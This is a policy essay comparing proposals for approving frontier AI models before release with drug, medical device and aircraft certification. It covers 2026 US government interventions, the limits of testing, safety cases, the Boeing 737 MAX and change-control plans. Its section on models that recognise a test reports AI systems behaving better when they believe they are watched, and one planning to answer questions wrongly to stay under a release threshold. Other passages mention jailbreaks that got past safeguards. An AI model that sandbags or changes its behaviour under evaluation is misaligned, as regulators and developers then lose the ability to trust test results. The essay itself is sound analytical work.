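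- give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company had also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also refused harmless requests from programmers more often.

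Within eighteen days, Anthropic went from selling a model freely to promising the government an early look at future ones. This was formally closer to a recall than to a control on market entry, because Fable was already on sale. A drug company can normally expect a hearing before the FDA withdraws an approval, but Anthropic got neither a hearing nor a published standard. In its statement of 12 June, the company nevertheless supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

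### The delayed GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

Officials raised the same concerns about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, but before its launch rather than after. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model was about as capable as Mythos, and that they were not toughening policy in general.

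OpenAI started the limited preview on 26 June. It suggested customers and the government gave feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks. The Commerce Department then reportedly approved a wider release after further tests (Politis, *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the release date as 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

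For those two weeks the United States had something very like a market gate. Officials tested a product, decided who could have it in the meantime and then agreed to its general release. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best model, which must have made refusing look risky.

The framework that Executive Order 14409 called for might have turned these improvisations into a regular procedure. The administration had finished it by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, wrote to the administration asking what standards it applied, which laws it relied on and how a company could appeal. The senators accepted that the security concerns may have been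 real, but they worried most that customers who could lose an American model overnight would switch to Chinese ones (Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### Licensing without a licensing law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, went further and called the American arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It dislikes the FDA's approval process and would not want it for AI. But it thinks the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within limits set by Congress and subject to appeal. The White House, by contrast, had withheld and re-released models without telling anyone what had made them dangerous or what would make them safe. Cato fears that a president could use such vague powers to punish companies he dislikes, and it wants Congress to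 write clear limits into law.

The due process charge is well founded, at least in Anthropic's case, because the company learned of the order on the afternoon it took effect, from a letter that did not explain the evidence. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch, so the episode is weaker evidence for Cato's further claim that companies will face retaliation if they do not submit to voluntary tests. It suggests instead that taking part gives a developer little protection, which could make the voluntary framework less attractive to others.

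The need for speed doesn't alone explain the lack of any formal procedure, though it is the government's best defence. A jailbreak can spread across the internet within hours and a hearing could take weeks, but drug law deals with this problem by allowing an emergency suspension first and a hearing afterwards. The need for secrecy about attack techniques doesn't explain it either, since officials could publish the rules of the process without publishing the tests.

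In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu proposes a more modest repair. She objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and judges which models reach it, so no one outside can catch a mistake. She would bring in federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit or university laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

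Assessors of this kind could make the technical judgements more reliable. They would do less to restrain a hostile administration, because the laboratories Liu names depend on Defense Department contracts and the government could still overrule them. Publishing the criteria would probably be a stronger restraint, since a company left off the list could at least show that it met them.

### The September accord and the bills in Congress

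On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision that each company should have: internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

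The accord's controls are meant to apply during training as well as after release, so they cover more research than the Chinese Measures do. But the accord does not require approval before release. An auditor would report to the company's board and could not stop a launch. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

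On the day of the signing, Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner promised to keep trying after the November elections.

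Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the Secure AI Act. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would make developers give the NSA a frontier model for testing at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. A developer that refused could pay $100,000 or more for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance from those tests. But a developer could ignore the guidance and release the model after 21 days. Like President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to share test results, the bill would require disclosure to the government without giving it a veto.

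A third text, a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September, came closer to controlling market entry. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

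California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

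## What would be approved, and on what evidence, when a product has no fixed use?

Regulators approve a product for a particular purpose. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a disease or condition in a particular group of patients. It authorizes a device for an intended use, and the FAA certifies an aircraft for a category of operations. A general-purpose AI model can write poems, find software flaws and advise on a divorce, and its developer can release it without choosing among these uses. A regulator would therefore have to decide what it was approving before deciding how to test the model.

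### What the purpose settles

A company that wants to sell a compound for heart failure tests it on patients with heart failure and counts deaths and hospital admissions. To sell the same compound for migraine, it would need different patients, a different measurement and probably a different dose.

A drug's intended use also determines how much harm is acceptable. According to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a "safe" drug can have side effects, as long as its benefits for a particular use outweigh its risks. A drug that weakens the immune system may be safe for treating leukaemia but not headaches. The label is also written for the approved use, and *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021) notes that its dosing advice and warnings do not cover other uses.

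A medical device's intended use depends on what the company means to sell. Under *Meaning of intended uses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can infer this from the device's advertising, sales talk, design or distribution. But the device does not gain a new intended use merely because the company knows that doctors use it for something else.

Aviation law restricts the user as well as the maker. Part 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations has a restricted category for aircraft that do particular jobs, such as spraying crops, spotting fish or towing banners. Such an aircraft has to be safe only within the limits set for its job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) limits an airliner to the kinds of operation that its category and installed equipment allow. The Code's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* forbids flying any aircraft outside the limits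 in its approved manual.

### What happens outside the purpose

Doctors have much more freedom than pilots. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, they may generally prescribe it for another, a practice called off-label use. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) classed 25 per cent of about 1.6 million American outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 as off-label. It counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the FDA had approved the drug. When it considered only the condition linked to that prescription, the off-label share rose to 44 per cent. Earlier estimates collected by Bodie range from 12 to 38 per cent, the lowest from clinics in Canada.

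Some off-label prescribing is good medicine. Bodie describes a study that checked 43 cancer drugs against a reference work Medicare uses to decide what to pay for. More than half of the accepted uses were off-label, and the researchers considered 91 per cent of those well accepted. But in a 2006 study of office-based doctors, only 27 per cent of off-label prescriptions had strong scientific support.

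The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety, for which its value is uncertain. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimated that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, at least 85 per cent of them off-label. Its makers have little reason to pay for new trials, because doctors already prescribe it without them.

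Off-label use shifts much of the responsibility to the doctor. The FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while the states license doctors. *The Law and Practice of Off-Label Prescribing and Physician Promotion* (Syed, Dixson and colleagues, 2021) explains that an injured patient can sue the doctor for negligence or for failing to obtain informed consent. When it was written, no appeals court had ruled that doctors must tell patients that a use is off-label.

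The company remains responsible for what it promotes. In 2003 the maker of Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, asked the psychiatrist Peter Gleason to tell other doctors about his experience prescribing it for depression and fibromyalgia. His prescriptions were legal, but three years later the authorities arrested him over the talks. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and gave up his medical licence. In 2012 an appeals court overturned, on free-speech grounds, the conviction of a salesman involved in the same promotion, though its ruling binds only New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

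This arrangement would work badly for a chatbot. A doctor who prescribes off-label can examine the patient and can lose their licence. If someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, there may be no professional involved. A developer could win approval for a narrow purpose, such as drafting letters, while knowing that its customers would use the model for many other things. Aviation's rule would also be hard to apply, since it would forbid millions of people to ask questions outside an approved list.

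### The model, the system or the application

A regulator could approve the model itself. *Certified Safe* favours this because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they all follow much the same steps. If a model has learned how to attack a power grid, that knowledge is in its weights, so a single set of tests could protect everyone who might suffer from its misuse. Users of an open-weight model may also discard everything except the weights, so the weights are the only part that the developer can submit for approval with any confidence that users will keep it.

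But users can also alter the weights. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies along the distribution chain can change a model's risks. Some fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Others add scaffolding, which is software that helps the model plan, use tools and check its work. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that many such improvements raised performance on particular tasks as much as using five times the training computation would, usually for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

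With so many versions, it is hard to decide which ones need a new approval, though a new model built in nearly the same way as an approved one may not need a full review. The variety also makes it hard to learn from experience. Doctors can add up reports from thousands of patients who take the same molecule, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but reports from a hundred companies that have each altered a model describe a hundred somewhat different products.

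Another option is to approve the system, meaning the model with its tools and safeguards. Approving the model alone could not have distinguished Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards. Approving the system could also cover a model's permission to browse the web, run programs or spend money, each of which increases the damage an error can do.

Approving the final system is difficult because the model's developer often doesn't build it. A small company may connect a hosted model to a customer's email and bank account. The company knows what its product does but can't examine the weights, and the model's developer may not know the product exists. Approval also depends on the safeguards staying in place, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without them.

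Approving each use of AI separately would come closest to drug approval. A regulator could test whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, or whether a tutoring program improves exam results, and weigh the benefits against the errors. AI Now prefers controls of this kind for the same reason. But they wouldn't stop a criminal from using a general model to break into a hospital's computers, because the criminal wouldn't apply for approval. A general assistant also has no obvious use to test, and if the company listed every use, the regulator would have more than it could assess.

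Approving models and applications separately looks more practical. A regulator could examine the model for severe dangers that do not depend on any particular product, and examine applications only in fields such as medicine, where errors can seriously hurt someone. Aviation regulators similarly certify engines separately from the aircraft that use them. The European Union's AI Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk applications.

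A regulator deciding whether to approve a general AI model would have no clear way to compare its benefits and risks. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks who would define safety, and argues that any assessment must count the benefits that people lose while they wait. A regulator can estimate those benefits for a heart drug from a trial, but the benefits of a general model are the sum of millions of uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet.

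### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a regulator has chosen a unit and wants to know how often it gives dangerous answers. Testers ask it *n* questions and find no failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the clean result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5 per cent:

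(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound, so the tests can't rule out any rate below it, including zero.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures in a billion similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
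| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Drug trials have the same limitation. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring a drug after approval. But a popular AI model can answer a billion requests quickly, so even a rare failure could happen many times before anyone noticed.

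The calculation also assumes that testers draw their questions at random from the requests the model will receive. If they write 10,000 questions by slightly rewording 50 scenarios, they learn much less than the table suggests. The same is true if the public asks about things the testers did not think of.

Misuse breaks the assumption completely, because attackers do not choose questions at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. People with ordinary questions will hardly ever use it. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 phrasings a day will find one in about ten days on average, and can then reuse it and publish it for others. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

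Testers can search for weaknesses in the same way, a practice the industry calls red teaming. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The work was getting harder, and its experts needed about 40 times as long to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they had for a model released six months earlier. But a red team that finds nothing has shown only that its own methods failed. Fable 5 had been through thousands of hours of such testing before Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak.

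### Why more testing does not solve the problem

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

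AI developers can run far more copies than an aircraft maker can, and by the same arithmetic, a million copies would need little more than a year of testing. But Butler and Finelli also note that testers must check whether each answer is right. People cannot read billions of chatbot answers, and if another AI model grades them, its mistakes can affect the result.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to watch a program improve as programmers correct it and assume that the trend will continue. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over six corrections. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

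The second shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. This works very well if the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because cases that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for the others.

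AI developers use layers of protection for a similar reason. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a classifier that checks each conversation. If each layer independently missed one attack in 1,000, both together would miss one in a million. But wording that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too, especially if both were trained on similar data. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept the one-in-a-million figure unless someone has attacked the two layers together.

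Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims about software. Such claims are enough for many products. If a city wants a chatbot that gives wrong advice on parking permits less than 1 per cent of the time, 300 representative questions answered without an error would be reasonable evidence. Testing is inadequate mainly where a single failure could be disastrous.

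### Dangers without a probability

A failure rate is useful only if somebody knows what to count. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described situations where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Drug regulators have decades of figures on liver damage, but nobody has comparable figures on how often an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon, and even one such event could be unacceptable.

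Sometimes people can't even make the list. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether an institution would survive a crisis. The tests regulators ran before 2008 did not include a fall in house prices nearly as severe as the one that happened. AI testers can make the same mistake, particularly when a new model has abilities that earlier ones lacked.

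Carpenter and Ezell warn against regulating on the basis of the worst outcome anyone can imagine, and say that an assessment should consider how people would respond to a danger as well as the danger itself. But a regulator that can't estimate probabilities has to make a judgement it can't derive from test results. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

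### Models that recognise a test

Every test discussed so far assumes that the product behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. But car regulators learned in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges.

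A model's recognition that it is being tested can also change the result. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing group, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In one OpenAI model, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced the bad behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

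A model could also appear less capable than it is. In one of the same group's scenarios, documents stated that developers would not release a model that scored above 50 per cent on a chemistry test. The model's reasoning sometimes included a plan to get questions wrong to stay below the limit. An approval that depends on a model failing to do something dangerous could therefore be mistaken.

By early 2026, models' ability to recognize tests had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. Apollo Research found no serious misconduct in its preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested, Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 experts, warned that models now distinguish tests from real use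 more often and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

One way around this is to build tests from real conversations, which are harder to recognise. Another is to look inside the model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested, it behaved somewhat worse, which gave them a rough idea of how much the ordinary tests had missed. Carpenter and Ezell saw promise in combining behavioural tests with methods of this kind, although in 2024 it was unclear how well those methods would work on large models.

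### Testing for a few named dangers

A regulator could avoid many of these problems by testing only whether a model can do a few especially dangerous things, instead of trying to prove that it is safe for every purpose. The American government's classified cyber benchmark takes this approach to attacks on computer systems.

Tests of ability also need fewer trials than tests of reliability, because a model that breaks into a well-defended network once has shown that it can. Testers can imitate a determined attacker by giving the model good tools, removing its safeguards and letting it try repeatedly. If it still fails by a wide margin, its developer has a fairly strong argument for release that holds whatever people later use the model for.

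The argument weakens as the model comes closer to succeeding. The model may have failed because the testers lacked skill or time, or because it recognised the test and underperformed, and better scaffolding may later supply what was missing. Testing against a short list also misses any danger not on the list. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each as two of the main obstacles to its own proposal.

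Regulators would also have to decide what to compare a model with. Anthropic found that several less capable models could detect the software flaws at the centre of the Fable dispute. If an ability is already widely available, blocking another model that has it may achieve little. But if regulators always accept any ability that existing models already have, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

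A regulator cannot decide what to do with a dangerous model from a test of its abilities alone, because the same skill that lets the model attack a network can help the network's owner repair it. Unless the regulator wants to ban every such model, it also has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are adequate, and the regulator decides whether to accept the explanation.

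In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer might make that its AI model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it behaves reliably even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them from Britain's AI Security Institute, worked out an example of the first kind for cyberattacks. They identified ways an attacker might use a model, chose a test task to represent each, and used the results to argue that the model would not help attackers enough to matter.

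The developer of a more capable model would need a longer argument. The developer might concede that the model can find serious software flaws, then present evidence that the safeguards block most harmful requests, that staff would notice and stop an attacker who got through, and that nobody could easily steal the weights. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. The argument would apply only to that combination of model, safeguards and users, so the developer would have to define what is being approved.

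A safety case can thus use information that a pass mark leaves out, but it can also be well written and still hide what its writers don't know. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had treated it as paperwork to finish. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved.

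A company that wants to release its product has a reason to look only for supporting evidence. The regulator therefore needs people with the skill and access to look for flaws in the company's argument, but AI developers are often reluctant to share details of their models. Close supervision can also require a large staff. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022.

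## What happens to an approval when the product keeps changing?

An approval covers the version of a product that the regulator examined, but most products change afterwards. Suppliers close, engineers find faults, and customers ask for improvements. Companies would put off repairs if every change needed a new approval, but if no change did, a company could win approval for one product and sell another. Regulators therefore sort changes by how much harm they might do.

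### How drugs, devices and aircraft may change

The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug into three groups. A company needs approval before it may sell a drug with a major change, such as a new formula. For most moderate changes, the company notifies the FDA and waits 30 days in case the agency objects, but the company may add a stronger warning to the label immediately. It lists minor changes, such as removing a colouring, in an annual report. The company can also ask the FDA to approve a test plan for a future manufacturing change. If the changed drug passes those tests, the company can usually use a lighter form of reporting.

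The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The test is stricter for a device with a PMA, where the FDA says any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a further application. In both cases the company makes the first judgement. If it decides that a change falls below the threshold, it records the change and proceeds without applying, and the FDA may not look at that record until it inspects the company.

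An aircraft maker that wants to change a certified design applies for an amended type certificate. Another company, such as one that turns passenger jets into freighters, applies for a supplemental type certificate. If the change would require the FAA to investigate nearly the whole design again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

A separate rule, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, determines which safety rules the changed aircraft must meet. In principle these are the latest ones, but the applicant may rely on older rules where the change is not "significant", where it does not affect a part, or where the newer rules would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. For example, replacing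 piston engines with turbines normally counts as significant.

All these rules depend on someone predicting the effect of a change before anyone has much experience of it. The company that wants the change usually makes the prediction.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and in 2017 the FAA approved it with an amended type certificate. Treating the MAX as another version of the 737 saved Boeing a lot of work. It also appealed to airlines, because their pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required training in a flight simulator.

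The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to lift the nose, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tailplane to push the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed. It needed two signals to start, one from a sensor that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air and one showing unusually strong forces on the aircraft. It could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees.

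Test flights in 2016 showed that the MAX also needed help at low speed. Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

The FAA did not fully understand the new version. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Those training officials had agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury later acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged.

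Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX led its MCAS flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the tailplane motor and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, although it estimated in a December analysis that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault was not corrected. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. American authorities grounded the MAX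 three days later and let it return after 20 months, with software that compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too far.

A panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that the review of the MAX had concentrated on the parts that changed and paid too little attention to how the changes affected the whole aircraft and its pilots. The FAA had excused Boeing from fitting a modern cockpit warning system, which a new type certificate might have required. But a new certificate would not by itself have revealed that Boeing had expanded MCAS. The FAA relied on an outdated description of the system, and Boeing did not make sure that everyone who needed the new one received it.

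In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and to report later changes to them. It also tightened control of the company employees who sign approvals for the FAA, and told the FAA to revise the rules on changed designs so that reviewers consider the aircraft as a whole. The law set a deadline after which new certificates would require modern cockpit warnings, but in 2022 Congress exempted the remaining versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

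### Approving changes in advance

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but makers of AI devices expect to keep improving them, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. If they file a new application for each significant improvement, patients wait for better software. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a company ask for approval of future changes along with the device itself. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, more than two years before Congress expressly authorized them in December 2022.

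The current advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency first issued in December 2024 and reissued the following August. A plan has three parts. Take a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, whose maker expects to retrain it each year:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and their limits. The maker might propose to retrain the program on newer scans and to make it work with two more types of scanner.
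- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change. It specifies the test data, the pass marks, the steps for installing the new version and the way hospitals will hear about it. The test scans must not have been part of the training, and should generally come from other hospitals.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

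If the retrained program passes, the maker can install it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the old version stays in use. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international group of device regulators, advises makers to assess changes together as well as one by one, since two changes that are harmless on their own can interact. It also says a company that wants to revise its plan will probably need a new authorization.

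A PCCP cannot give the device a new intended use, so the stroke program could not start detecting tumours under its plan, however accurate it was. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists other changes that do not suit a plan, including fixes prompted by a safety problem or recall, new groups of patients, and most changes that would need new clinical data. The FDA's guidance covers software that retrains itself automatically, but *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review article, says that a plan does not allow a device to learn without limits or a company to replace the model at will.

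*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring. Its maker carried out the update under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, both for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to show that the new version did no worse than the previous one in specific patient groups.

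Comparing each version with the original targets prevents a slow decline. If a plan instead let each version miss one more stroke in every 100 than the version before it, the program could be missing ten more in every 100 after ten updates, even though every update had passed. Congress guarded against a similar decline from one product to the next. A company that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with a device that has a PCCP must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan, so those changes cannot lengthen the chain of comparisons.

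Few companies use PCCPs. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity but could not identify its cause. One likely reason is that a company must predict its improvements and design tests for them when it most wants to get its first version approved.

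Use of predetermined change control plans is growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, counted 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. It found nothing in the devices' public summaries about continuous monitoring or how far performance must fall before the maker retrains the program. The FDA may have this information, but hospitals that buy the devices cannot see it.

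The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, so a vague definition might exempt many changes from reassessment.

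### Certifying the company instead of the product

The FDA once tried certifying companies to avoid reviewing every change to their products. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot programme called Pre-Cert. The agency would judge whether a company had a sound record and culture in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that passed could release lower-risk medical software after a shorter review, or with none, and monitor how it performed.

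The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. The law requires it to decide whether a particular device is safe and effective, and the agency concluded that it could not replace that decision with a judgement about the company unless Congress changed the law. It had tested the idea only on products that took the De Novo route, and companies put forward few suitable ones. The FDA also could not compel companies in the pilot to supply the data it wanted, and several senators had questioned whether the programme was legal. That December, Congress authorized PCCPs but not company certification.

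Certifying companies rather than each version of a product would suit AI developers, who may change a model many times a year. But a company's good record is weak evidence that an unusual change is safe. Boeing had been building airliners for decades when it extended MCAS, and the FAA already trusted Boeing's employees with much of the certification work.

### Provisional permission

Some regulators would instead give permission in stages. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a commission on AI in healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission compared its proposal to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight restrictions. If it performed well, the MHRA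 would grant a fuller authorization, and monitoring would continue while the device stayed in use.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI argued that existing rules suit products that regulators can reliably assess at a single point in time, whereas AI products may change quickly and perform differently between hospitals. The early users would be healthcare providers that had shown they were ready to manage the risks, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission also wants the MHRA to be able to fine manufacturers that break the rules. The government has promised a formal response to these recommendations.

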